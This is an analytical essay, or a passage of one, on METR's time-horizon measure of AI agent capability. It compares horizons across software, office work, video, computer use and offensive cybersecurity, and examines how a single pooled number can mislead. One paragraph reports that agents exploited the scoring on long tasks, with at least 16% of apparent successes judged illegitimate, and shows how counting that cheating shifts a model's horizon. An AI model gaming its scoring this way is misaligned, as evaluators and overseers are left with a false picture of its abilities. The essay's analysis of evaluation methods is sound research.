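METR describes computer use as about two years behind the first group. This follows from the 50-fold gap, which is 5.6 doublings, or about 23 months at four months per doubling. Part of the gap may come from one narrow weakness, inaccurate mouse clicks, which OSWorld's developers found in more than 75% of the failures they examined. An agent that plans well but misses the button will fail at long and short tasks alike. METR notes that this may not explain the poor results on WebArena, where agents can read a page's structure instead of looking at the screen.

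The levels also depend on whose completion times METR used. For MATH, one METR researcher timed himself on 28 questions. For LiveCodeBench, he used his typical times from preparing for job interviews: 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard problems. The times for SWE-bench Verified are estimates for engineers who already know the codebase, whereas METR times newcomers on its own suite. As METR's test with its own repository showed, this difference alone can shorten a horizon severalfold.

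The comparison doesn't follow the same agents across benchmarks, which is a bigger limitation for testing whether a single ability explains their success. Each leaderboard covers different models in different scaffolds, and METR draws each trend through only the agents that set a new record. If one developer led in mathematics and another in computer use, both trends could still rise at the same pace. METR's results therefore show that progress is fast in many domains, but not that the agents ahead in one domain are also ahead in the others.

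### Work in which length hardly matters

METR left video understanding out of its main comparison because success barely depended on the length of the video. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, its success rate would fall to 50% only for videos longer than about 1,000 minutes. These two scores imply a slope of roughly 0.15, and METR considers a horizon meaningless when most models have a slope below 0.25.

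The length of a video may be a poor measure of how long a person needs to answer a question about it, since they can skip to the relevant part. METR tested this on CG-Bench, a benchmark that marks the segments needed for each answer. For OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, each doubling of the relevant footage lowered the success rate by only 0.9 percentage points, and the 95% interval included zero. Success can also appear unrelated to difficulty in programming when difficulty is measured poorly. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance software jobs, o1's success did not depend significantly on how much a job paid.

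In ordinary office work, the time a task takes a human only weakly predicts whether a model will succeed at it. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 ratings of 41 language models' answers to text-based tasks from a US government catalogue of occupations. Workers with relevant experience judged whether a manager would accept each answer without edits. On average, the models passed 60% of the time. A tenfold increase in human time lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27, a slope of 0.08 per doubling. The steepest slope among the 22 job families was 0.12, for personal care and service. By METR's rule, none of the families would have a meaningful horizon.

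The same regression gave a slope four times as steep for Kwa and colleagues' data as for office work. Leaving out the shortest tasks hardly changed this difference, and to explain it, workers' time estimates would typically have to be off by a factor of 5.5, which is implausibly large. Mertens and colleagues think the more likely reason is that METR's tasks have more definite right answers. They say disagreement between raters could also flatten the office-work curve, but they expect little bias from it.

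With such a flat slope, a small change in the standard for success produces an enormous change in the horizon. Solving their fitted curves for 50% success gives these values:

| Standard for success | Average success rate | 50% horizon implied by the curve |
|---|---|---|
| At least minimally sufficient | 60% | 100 hours |
| At least as good as an average worker | 50% | 2.6 hours |
| Better than an average worker | 27% | 0.2 seconds |

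More data can change the horizon almost as much. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, quotes the study's first version, published in April, in which the best models of mid-2024 succeeded half the time on tasks of three to four hours. In the July version, the best models from the same period reached 60% on tasks of an hour and a half. That implies a 50% horizon of 20 to 50 hours, depending on the exact slope of success rate against task length.

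The flat slope also explains why horizons in office work seem to grow so fast. Mertens and colleagues report a doubling time of 2.7 months, shorter than METR's for software. Over the 15 months they studied, success on tasks of an hour and a half rose from 60% to a little over 70%, or about 0.44 in log-odds. Dividing that gain by a slope of 0.08 gives more than five doublings of the horizon. With METR's slope of 0.6, the same gain would be less than one doubling, and the doubling time would be about 20 months. Measured in log-odds, software agents improved almost five times as fast as language models did at office work (0.14 a month against 0.03). Mertens and colleagues point out this distortion and prefer to track success rates.

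Their results by job family are better evidence about abilities. Newer models improved by similar amounts in most job families, as they would if one ability helped everywhere. But an average over many models can't show whether individual models are stronger in some job families than others. The survey could help show this, because it has about 67 ratings for each combination of model and job family. If the ratings are independent, that is enough to estimate a model's log-odds of success in a job family to within about 0.25.

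About half of the job families have significantly negative slopes, and the rest have slopes indistinguishable from zero. Some of the slopes in the second group are uncertain because they come from small samples. For example, the slope for legal work is 0.07 per tenfold increase in time, with a standard error of 0.20, so it doesn't differ significantly from the slope of −0.29 for computing and mathematics. The slope for healthcare practitioners is −0.06, with a standard error of 0.07, and it does differ significantly from the slope for computing and mathematics.

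### Horizons in cybersecurity

Cybersecurity horizons are the easiest to compare with METR's, because several groups have copied its method. Peters (2025), in *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, tested models on 552 tasks from five benchmarks, ranging from single terminal commands to contest problems that took the fastest human team 25 hours. The best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of about six minutes, and the horizon had doubled roughly every five months.

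Lyptus Research, a safety research organisation, published a larger study in 2026. It used Peters's five benchmarks and two more that contain real software vulnerabilities. Ten security professionals helped calibrate the human times. According to the passages Clark quotes, horizons doubled every 9.8 months from 2019 and every 5.7 months from 2024. Two models from early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, had horizons of 3.2 and 3.1 hours, above both trend lines.

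The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses its own private tasks and focuses on 80% horizons. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, estimates that time horizons on cyber tasks have doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Half a year earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did much better than either trend predicted. AISI can't yet tell whether they belong to a new, faster trend.

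The table compares these doubling times with those for METR's suite.

| Source | Domain | Success rate | Period | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters | Cybersecurity | 50% | 2019 to mid-2025 | 5 |
| Lyptus | Cybersecurity | 50% | 2019 to early 2026 | 9.8 |
| Lyptus | Cybersecurity | 50% | 2024 to early 2026 | 5.7 |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | 80% | Late 2024 to February 2026 | 4.7 |
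| AISI, from METR's results | Mostly software | 80% | Since late 2024, without Mythos Preview | 4.2 |
| METR | Mostly software | 50% | 2019 to late 2025 | 6.5 |
| METR | Mostly software | 50% | 2023 to late 2025 | 4.3 |
| METR | Mostly software | 50% | 2024 to late 2025 | 2.9 |

AISI's doubling times of 4.7 months for security and 4.2 months for software are the most comparable pair, because they use the same success rate and cover nearly the same period. The difference between them is too small to mean much, since leaving out any one model moves the security estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's doubling time since 2023 fell by more than that, from 165 to 131 days, when METR revised its task suite in January 2026.

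Lyptus's results suggest a larger gap, because horizons since 2024 took twice as long to double in security as on METR's suite. The studies end at different times and cover different models. They also limit agents differently, which could account for some of the gap.

### Token limits, human times and long tasks

Agents can work for longer if evaluators let them use more tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Lyptus allowed two million tokens per task for its main results. When it allowed ten million, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose by 1.8 doublings, from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, with no change in the model, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

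Newer models gain more from extra tokens. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the token limit added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, and models from November 2025 kept improving at limits where older ones had nearly stopped. The agents solved about 8% of the tasks only after AISI raised the limit from 10 to 50 million tokens. AISI cites METR's results as a sign that these gains may not extend to all software work. In its original study, METR gave agents enough tokens that more would not have helped.

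A fixed token limit in security and a generous one in software would understate how fast security horizons grow, because the fixed limit holds back the newest agents most. Success in security would then seem to depend less on general ability than it does. Two agents of the same age could also seem to have different ability profiles only because one uses fewer tokens to do the same work. AISI keeps its limit at 2.5 million tokens so that results remain comparable over time. Without a limit, recent models succeed too often for AISI to calculate their horizons.

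The studies also measured human times differently. For the hardest contest problems, Peters used the time of the first team to solve each one, and these times also anchored many of the estimates for other tasks. In a discussion of the results, Peters agreed that this could explain much of the gap between security horizons and METR's software horizons. If those teams were five times as fast as the professionals METR hires, correcting for this would raise a six-minute horizon to 30 minutes. But the correction would be the same for every agent, so it could not change their order.

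AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six of its tasks take eight hours or more, and few of these have timed attempts. All the longer tasks in *extending cyber task horizons* came from hacking contests, which Peters (2025) calls a narrow slice of real offensive work. An agent that is good at contests could therefore get a long security horizon without being equally good at the rest of the domain.

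METR's software horizons have become harder to measure as well. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR judged at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks over eight hours illegitimate because the agents had exploited the scoring. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR calculated a horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if it excludes runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considers none of these figures robust. An agent's ratio of software to security horizon could therefore vary more than twentyfold depending on how cheating is treated on software tasks alone.

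### The same agents in software and security

The table gives the horizons of five AI models in both domains, with METR's 95% intervals where available. METR's suite includes some security tasks, so its horizons are not purely for software.

| AI model | Success rate | Software horizon | Security horizon | Software ÷ security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50% | 2 seconds | About 30 seconds (Lyptus) | 0.07 |
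| o3 | 50% | 121 minutes (74–201) | About 6 minutes (Peters) | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 12 hours (5.3–60.6) | 3.2 hours (Lyptus) | 3.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | About 20–30 minutes | 16 minutes (AISI) | 1.3–1.9 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 80% | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) | Probably over 8 hours (AISI) | Probably under 0.4 |

Two entries are rough estimates. The software figure for Sonnet 4.5 is its 50% horizon of 122 minutes divided by four to six, the usual ratio between 50% and 80% horizons. AISI does not state a horizon for Mythos Preview in its text, but the model succeeded in every run on all six tasks of eight hours or more.

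The ratio varies widely, but most of the variation probably comes from the measurements. GPT-2's estimated security horizon is 30 seconds, 15 times its software horizon, but Peters's trend line would put its security horizon well under a second. The security benchmarks test models this weak mainly on one-line terminal commands, so the resulting horizons are a poor measure of security skills. This measurement problem also explains why Lyptus and Peters disagree so much about the doubling time since 2019.

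The difference between o3 and Opus 4.6 has a similar explanation, because their security horizons come from different studies. On Lyptus's trend line, an agent released in April 2025, when o3 came out, would have a security horizon of somewhat under an hour, not six minutes. o3's software horizon would be a little over twice as long, a ratio closer to Opus 4.6's 3.8 than to 20. More tokens would also reduce Opus 4.6's ratio. If its security horizon grew as much as GPT-5.3 Codex's did with ten million tokens, it would reach about 11 hours, nearly the same as its software horizon.

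Even the factor of 20 between o3's two horizons may correspond to a moderate difference in ability. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty on METR's suite barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. If it rises as little in security, an agent needs little more ability for a 30-minute horizon than for a six-minute one. The gap would then amount to about two doublings instead of more than four.

The comparison between domains also depends on the success rate used to define the horizon. In *Autonomy frontier tracker*, a hobby dashboard that splits METR's runs by domain, mathias3 reports that success falls especially fast with task length in cybersecurity and reasoning. A steeper curve brings the 80% horizon closer to the 50% one. If an agent had equal 50% horizons in software and security, but slopes of 0.6 in software and 0.9 in security, its 80% horizon would be 1.7 times as long in security.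 This may partly explain why Sonnet 4.5's ratio at 80% is lower than Opus 4.6's ratio at 50%.

Two agents' ratios could differ by chance because of errors in four horizon estimates, two for each agent. If each estimate has a standard error of half a doubling, as METR's typical intervals imply, the difference between the agents' log ratios has a standard error of one doubling, so the ratios would have to differ by about a factor of four to be significantly different. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* argues that METR's intervals are too wide to separate even GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which clearly differ in capability. That overstates the problem for comparisons within one suite, because the intervals include the error from sampling a new set of tasks, and agents that attempt the same tasks share much of that error.

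Some error remains even when the tasks are identical. In January 2026, METR reran its original tasks on new evaluation software, which also changed the scaffold. Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. Sonnet 4.5 thus gained 0.7 doublings relative to o3, though the domain stayed the same. When METR also revised the task suite, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and one GPT-4 version's fell by 57%, a relative change of 1.9 doublings. Differences of this size between a software study and a security study are therefore weak evidence of domain-specific ability.

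#### Changes in order

If a single ability explained agents' success, they would rank in the same order in both domains. Peters found one exception, in which o4-mini had a slightly longer security horizon than o3 but o3 did better on HCAST. Each model attempted each security task only once, and o4-mini was ahead by just a few tasks. Peters found no errors in the logs and attributes the result to chance.

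Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex have almost equal security horizons. In software, the OpenAI models released just before and after GPT-5.3 Codex have horizons of 5.9 and 5.7 hours, according to Metavert, about half that of Opus 4.6. If GPT-5.3 Codex is similar to them, its security horizon is about one doubling longer, relative to its software horizon, than Opus 4.6's. Without METR's public tasks, however, Opus 4.6's software horizon drops to about seven hours, and the difference shrinks to 0.3 doublings.

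Mythos Preview is the best candidate for a real exception. Its ratio differs from Sonnet 4.5's by about a factor of four, and AISI tested both models on the same suite with the same token limit. METR's two horizons for Mythos Preview imply about a 61% chance of success on a ten-hour software task. If ten-hour security tasks were equally hard for the model, and it always succeeded or always failed at each one, it would have about a 5% chance of solving all six of AISI's longest tasks.

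This is suggestive but not decisive. The interval for Mythos Preview's 50% software horizon extends to 55 hours, and at that value the chance of solving all six would be about 26%. METR regards any value above 16 hours as unreliable. METR also tested an early version of the model, while AISI's latest results come from a newer one. Mythos Preview is also the most extreme of the few models measured in both domains, which makes a result this unusual more likely to occur by chance.

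Even a real departure might not be specific to Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 also exceeded AISI's trend and succeeded in every run on five of the six long tasks, and on the sixth when the token limit was removed. If all the newest agents have improved faster in security than in software, a single ability with a higher loading in security could still explain the departure. A software horizon for GPT-5.5 could help to settle this, but METR has not published one. If it were much shorter than Mythos Preview's, the two agents' similar results in security would be evidence of agent-by-domain effects.

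Results can also differ within cybersecurity. In July 2026, AISI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), on short security tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. GLM-5.2 was further behind the leading closed models on the network attacks than on the short tasks, although in one attack it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to the eleventh step before it stalled. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the security skill for that step or the ability to sustain a long plan. Sustaining a long plan matters for long tasks in every domain, so a short security horizon doesn't necessarily indicate a weakness in security.

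An analyst could make a better comparison with the results METR and Lyptus have already published, since at least nine models appear in both studies. Excluding GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which are too weak for most security tasks, leaves GPT-4o, o3, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex. The analyst could plot these models' log security horizons against their log software horizons and measure the scatter around the best-fit line. With six models and a standard error of half a doubling per horizon, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting agent-by-domain differences only if their standard deviation were about 1.5 doublings, or nearly a factor of three.

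## What several abilities do to a single horizon number

For an agent with several abilities, METR's single horizon is a blend that depends on the mix of tasks.

### Two horizons in one number

Suppose a fifth agent, E, has a 50% horizon of 240 minutes in software and 30 minutes in cybersecurity, with a slope of 0.6 in both. At every task length, a share *w* of the tasks are software tasks and the rest are security tasks. E's average success rate on tasks with log human time *x* is

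$$P(x)=\frac{w}{1+e^{-\beta(\theta_s-x)}}+\frac{1-w}{1+e^{-\beta(\theta_c-x)}}$$

where θ_s and θ_c are the base-2 logarithms of 240 and 30.

If the suite has equal numbers of tasks in both domains, the pooled curve crosses 50% at about 85 minutes. That length is 1.5 doublings below E's software horizon and 1.5 above its security horizon, so E succeeds at 71% of software tasks and 29% of security tasks that long. These rates average to 50%, even though 85 minutes is far from E's horizon in both domains.

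Agent F has the two horizons swapped, 30 minutes in software and 240 in security, and its pooled horizon is also 85 minutes. When all agents share a slope, the fitted ability depends only on the weighted number of successes, not on which tasks the agent completed. *How to game the METR plot* shows something similar with real data by recovering METR's trend from agents' overall accuracy and an assumed slope of 0.7.

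Pooling also flattens the curve. Its slope near 85 minutes is about 0.49 instead of 0.6, because E fails many short security tasks and completes many long software tasks. An agent with an 85-minute horizon in both domains would have an 80% horizon of 17 minutes, but E's pooled 80% horizon is 13 minutes. E's 80% horizon is 48 minutes in software and 6 minutes in security.

The better summary, 13 or 17 minutes, depends on whether the 80% is the success rate over all tasks of a given length or the chance of success on a typical one. In a comment on *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistician who works with METR agrees that 80% horizons should be averages over tasks, and Nguyen and Fithian also average over the spread in difficulty. By that definition, 13 minutes is right for E, as long as the user's work has the same mix of domains as the suite.

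Errors in human times also flatten an agent's curve, so a flat curve is not good evidence that the agent has several abilities. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) puts the standard deviation of the error in an expert's time estimate at 1.05 natural-log units, or about 1.5 doublings. E's pooled horizon is the same distance from each of its domain horizons, so on tasks with estimated times this error alone would flatten the curve by a similar amount.

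If software makes up three quarters of the tasks, E's pooled horizon rises to about 150 minutes and F's falls to 48. The two agents tied on the balanced suite, but E now seems three times as capable as F, although neither has changed. Nguyen and Fithian define a time horizon relative to a distribution of tasks, so E's horizons of 85 minutes on the balanced suite and 150 minutes on the software-heavy one are both correct.

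### When long tasks are a different kind of work

So far the mix of domains has been the same at every length. Now suppose that the suite has eight tasks, each twice as long as the one before, from about 5 minutes to 11 hours. The four tasks under an hour are software tasks and the four over an hour are security tasks. Fitting METR's formula to E's and F's expected success rates gives these values:

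| | Agent E | Agent F |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon, with the agent's own slope | 72 minutes | 135 minutes |
| Fitted slope | 1.04 | 0.25 |
| 80% horizon, with the agent's own slope | 29 minutes | 2.7 minutes |
| 50% horizon, with a shared slope of 0.6 | 74 minutes | 93 minutes |

E's success rate drops from 82% on the longest software task to 29% on the shortest security task, so its fitted curve looks very steep. F's success rate rises from 43% to 71% between the same two tasks, which the fit can only approximate with a nearly flat curve. F has the longer 50% horizon, but its 80% horizon is less than a tenth of E's. The two have identical slopes within each domain, though someone who saw only the fits might think E is reliable up to a certain length and F is erratic. Fitting a shared slope removes most of this distortion.

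F also breaks an assumption behind the definition. Nguyen and Fithian require success to fall steadily as tasks get longer, so that only one task length gives a 50% success rate. But F has a 50% chance of success on both 30-minute software tasks and four-hour security tasks.

METR's suite is not divided this neatly, but METR says the types of task that happen to be common at a given length strongly influence the results. In the original suite, *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks of one to four hours, mostly security contests and machine learning jobs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours but never on the six tasks of two to four hours, most of which were security contests. Its estimated horizon was 59 minutes. The commentary suggests that Anthropic may have avoided training the model on security because such skills can be misused.

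That would be a real agent-by-domain effect, but chance could also explain it. A curve with a 59-minute horizon and a slope of 0.6 predicts about 29% success on tasks that take nearly three hours. If the model either always succeeds or always fails at a given task, the chance that it fails all six is about 13%.

In the newest tasks, length may be more closely tied to the kind of work. METR's November 2026 update to its measurements added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If the longest tasks are also the most open-ended, the best agents' horizons will depend partly on judgement, while older agents' horizons depend on well-specified programming. In METR's own account of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and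 colleagues (2026) also conclude that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

### How a trend can bend

A link between task domain and task length can change how fast progress appears to be. Suppose every agent's software horizon is eight times its security horizon, and both double every four months. On the suite where software tasks take less than an hour and security tasks take more, the length at which success falls below 50% grows with the software horizon until it reaches an hour. It stays there for 12 months, until the security horizon also reaches an hour, and then grows again. A fitted logistic curve would smooth this pause into a slowdown, even though both horizons grew steadily.

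A shared shift of three doublings is enough to produce this bend, so the bend is not evidence of several abilities. If agents' profiles differ, however, the bend also differs between developers. Agents like F, which have the longer horizon in security, would jump from one hour to eight as soon as their software horizon passed an hour.

Training that favours one domain can also change the slope of the trend, even on a suite with the same mix of tasks at every length. On the suite where three quarters of the tasks are software, E has a horizon of 150 minutes. Doubling its software horizon raises the single number to about 270 minutes, or 0.84 of a doubling, while doubling its security horizon raises it only to about 172 minutes, a fifth of a doubling. If a developer doubled one of these two horizons every four months, the single number would appear to double about every five months while the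 developer worked on software, and at first about every 20 months after it switched to security.

METR's trend seems to have become steeper around 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January 2026 revision, estimates that growth rose from threefold to about tenfold a year, which shortened the doubling time from 7.6 months to 3.6. It attributes the change to developers' growing use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. This method works best where software can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. METR notes that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to improve on with this method. Some of the acceleration may therefore be specific to work that software can check.

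If a general ability started to grow faster, the trend would bend in the same way. Telling the two explanations apart would require time horizons on hard-to-check work for agents from before and after 2024.

The choice of tasks has also changed the measured speed of progress, since METR's January 2026 revision of its task suite shortened the doubling time. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and says the revision showed the importance of defining the distribution of tasks it wants to measure. If newer agents are relatively better at the kinds of task METR added, the revision would shorten the doubling time even if the new tasks were no harder or easier on average.

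### What resampling captures

METR computes its confidence intervals with a bootstrap, which simulates drawing a new suite of tasks. METR picks task families at random from the existing ones, allowing repeats, then tasks within each family, then runs within each task. It refits the curve to each simulated suite and takes the interval from the spread of the resulting horizons.

Because the draws vary in their mix of domains, the interval includes some of the uncertainty that arises when success depends on several abilities. Suppose a suite has 80 equally weighted task families, half of them in software. In 95% of draws, between about 39% and 61% of the families will be in software, and this variation alone will make E's horizon range from about 66 to 110 minutes.

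The interval doesn't account for mixes that METR might have chosen on purpose. The simulated suites still average half software families, so E's 150 minutes on the software-heavy suite falls well outside the range that chance differences in mix produce. Resampling also can't add a domain that the suite lacks. The interval shows how much the horizon might vary over suites like METR's, so even a narrow interval can provide little information about other work.

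METR also resamples separately for each agent, so its intervals don't show how the errors in two agents' horizons are related. METR's January 2026 note on the measure's limitations says that comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the separate intervals imply, because models tend to succeed on the same tasks. But when two agents have opposite profiles, a change in the mix of domains moves their horizons in opposite directions, so the errors add up in the comparison. A draw with 61% software families gives E a horizon of 110 minutes and F 66, and a draw with 39% gives the reverse. The ratio of their horizons therefore ranges from 0.6 to 1.7 from the mix alone. METR could measure how the errors are related by applying the same draws to every agent.

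The intervals also omit errors in human times. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that including them widens the intervals by 14%. Counting failed human attempts, which METR ignores, raises horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If such an error affected only one domain, it would act as a shared shift in that domain.

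The assumed shape of the curve adds further uncertainty. METR estimates that other reasonable curve shapes lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Failures on very easy tasks have a large influence on the fit. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success for Claude Opus 4.6, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. The added successes made the curve steeper, and the suite has too few long tasks to constrain the curve at that end. So if an agent near the top of the suite's range fixed a weakness in one domain, but only on short tasks, its 50% horizon could fall.

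### When one number is enough

A single number works well if domains differ only by a shift that all agents share. Suppose every agent's security horizon is an eighth of its software horizon. The horizon from a balanced suite is then about 2.8 times shorter than the software horizon and 2.8 times longer than the security horizon for every agent. It therefore gives the correct order of agents and the correct doubling time, and anyone who knows the two factors can recover both domain horizons.

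It also works for long-run trends if the mix of tasks stays the same and agents' abilities in different domains are highly correlated. For agents with E's profile, changing the suite from half to three quarters software moves the horizon by 0.8 doublings. At a doubling time of seven months, this shifts the date when agents reach any given horizon by about six months, which matters little over a trend that runs from seconds to many hours. The January 2026 note's author similarly stands by the long-run slope and the extrapolation to one-month tasks in 2030, and considers the exact horizon of any one model less important. ErnestScribbler's check supports this, since the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, though none of the variations changed the mix of domains.

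Noise in the separate domain horizons is another reason to report one number. Suppose an agent has horizons in four domains, each with a standard error of one doubling, and agent-by-domain effects have a standard deviation of 0.7 doublings. After correction for shared shifts, the agent's average horizon would typically miss its true horizon in a given domain by 0.8 doublings, while the separate estimate for that domain would miss by a full doubling. The average estimates even a single domain's horizon better as long as the standard deviation of the effects is below the standard error of the domain horizons. Partial pooling would be more accurate than either, with a typical miss of 0.7 doublings.

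When human time predicts difficulty poorly, Nguyen and Fithian suggest plotting the fitted abilities themselves as the single index, which does not depend on converting difficulty back into minutes. This addresses a bad conversion from time to difficulty but does not account for a second ability, because E and F would still get the same value on a balanced suite.

### When one number misleads

The risks are greatest when someone uses a horizon from one mix of tasks to judge another kind of work. Suppose a regulator worried about cyberattacks decides to examine any agent with a horizon above two hours, and uses horizons from the suite in which three quarters of the tasks are software tasks. The regulator would examine E, whose horizon is 150 minutes, but not F, whose horizon is 48 minutes. But F is the agent that completes half of all four-hour security tasks, whereas a curve with a 48-minute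 horizon and a slope of 0.6 predicts that it would complete only 20% of them.

Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, estimates that if researchers had measured horizons on chess, they would have credited the AI systems of the early 1990s with tasks of hours or days. Ho admits that the calculation relies on a speculative conversion from chess ratings to human time, but the example still shows that a horizon depends on the kind of task measured. Ho also notes that the best systems of May 2025 scored just over 40% on OSWorld's computer tasks, which take people a median of 112 seconds, even though their horizons on software tasks were already about an hour.

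METR gives similar warnings. Its current page on time horizons says that a two-hour horizon does not mean an AI can do everything a person can do in two hours, and that METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. The January 2026 note estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world is only about two minutes. It also warns that the 80% horizon is not an independent estimate, because the same two numbers determine the whole curve. If an agent improves on long, hard tasks, its 80% horizon can get shorter because the curve flattens. This could happen if a developer improved only the agent's strongest domain.

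A single number also hides weaknesses that matter when work needs several skills at once. On a balanced suite, E has the same horizon as an agent with an 85-minute horizon in both domains. Suppose each agent attempts a job with a software part and a security part of equal length, and has to succeed at both. If the chances multiply, E succeeds half the time when each part takes about 22 minutes, or 45 minutes in total. The other agent succeeds half the time when each part takes 31 minutes, or about an hour in total.

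AI research may be work of this kind. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that METR's staff found none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If research needs both good code and good judgement about what to study, a long software horizon will overstate how much of it agents can do alone. These tests don't show whether some agents have better judgement than their coding ability predicts, so a weakness shared by all agents could explain the results. The weakness matters for forecasts of automated research whether or not it is shared.

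### Reporting more than one number

The table shows what E and F would look like under several ways of reporting, assuming no estimation error.

| What METR would report | Agent E | Agent F |
|---|---|---|
| One horizon, balanced suite | 85 minutes | 85 minutes |
| One horizon, three quarters software | 150 minutes | 48 minutes |
| Domain horizons | Software 240, security 30 | Software 30, security 240 |
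| General horizon with a spread | 85 minutes, give or take a factor of 2.8 | The same |
| Lowest domain horizon | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |

Domain horizons are the most informative, and a regulator concerned with cyberattacks would need them. Partial pooling makes them less noisy but can obscure how unusual agents differ across domains. With a standard error of one doubling per domain and typical effects of 0.7 doublings, it would pull E's horizons to about 120 and 60 minutes, which hides most of the difference. Halving the standard errors would give about 170 and 43 minutes. Partial pooling is safest when METR also publishes the unpooled estimates, so that readers can see how much of a flat profile comes from the data.

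Stating the weights takes less work, because it needs no new tasks. METR would state what share of the horizon comes from each domain and keep the shares fixed when it revises the suite. If it also published a success curve for each domain, users could apply their own weights. A company whose work is nine tenths software would calculate a horizon of about 200 minutes for E and 36 for F. Nguyen and Fithian already score their models under three weightings, one that counts tasks equally, one that counts task families equally, and a compromise between the two. They describe the choice of weighting as a choice of which prediction problems to average over. Domain weights would extend the same idea. But weights can't reduce the noise in a domain with few tasks, and giving such a domain more weight makes the overall horizon noisier.

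Readers can use the spread around a general horizon to judge how far to trust the number in a domain that METR has not measured. The spread doesn't show where an agent is strong, so E and F still look the same. It has to include shared shifts as well as agent-by-domain effects. A factor of 2.8 would badly understate the uncertainty about visual computer use, where horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than in software. Estimating the spread properly requires many domains, and METR's suite has four.

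The lowest domain horizon suits jobs that need every skill. E can manage 22 minutes for each part of the combined job. Its lowest horizon, 30 minutes, is much closer to that than 85 minutes is, but it is still too high because E can also fail at the part it is good at. The lowest horizon is also worth tracking over time because, according to METR, the date at which AI automates research or the wider economy probably depends on the last skills that agents acquire. However, METR has measured few domains with short horizons and does not know whether the horizons in those domains will catch up.

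Noise biases the lowest horizon estimate downward. If an agent has the same true horizon in four domains and each estimate has a standard error of one doubling, the lowest estimate will on average be about half the true value. With ten domains it will be about a third. The lowest horizon also falls whenever someone adds a domain in which agents do badly, such as making coffee, so it is meaningful only for a named job and the skills that job requires.
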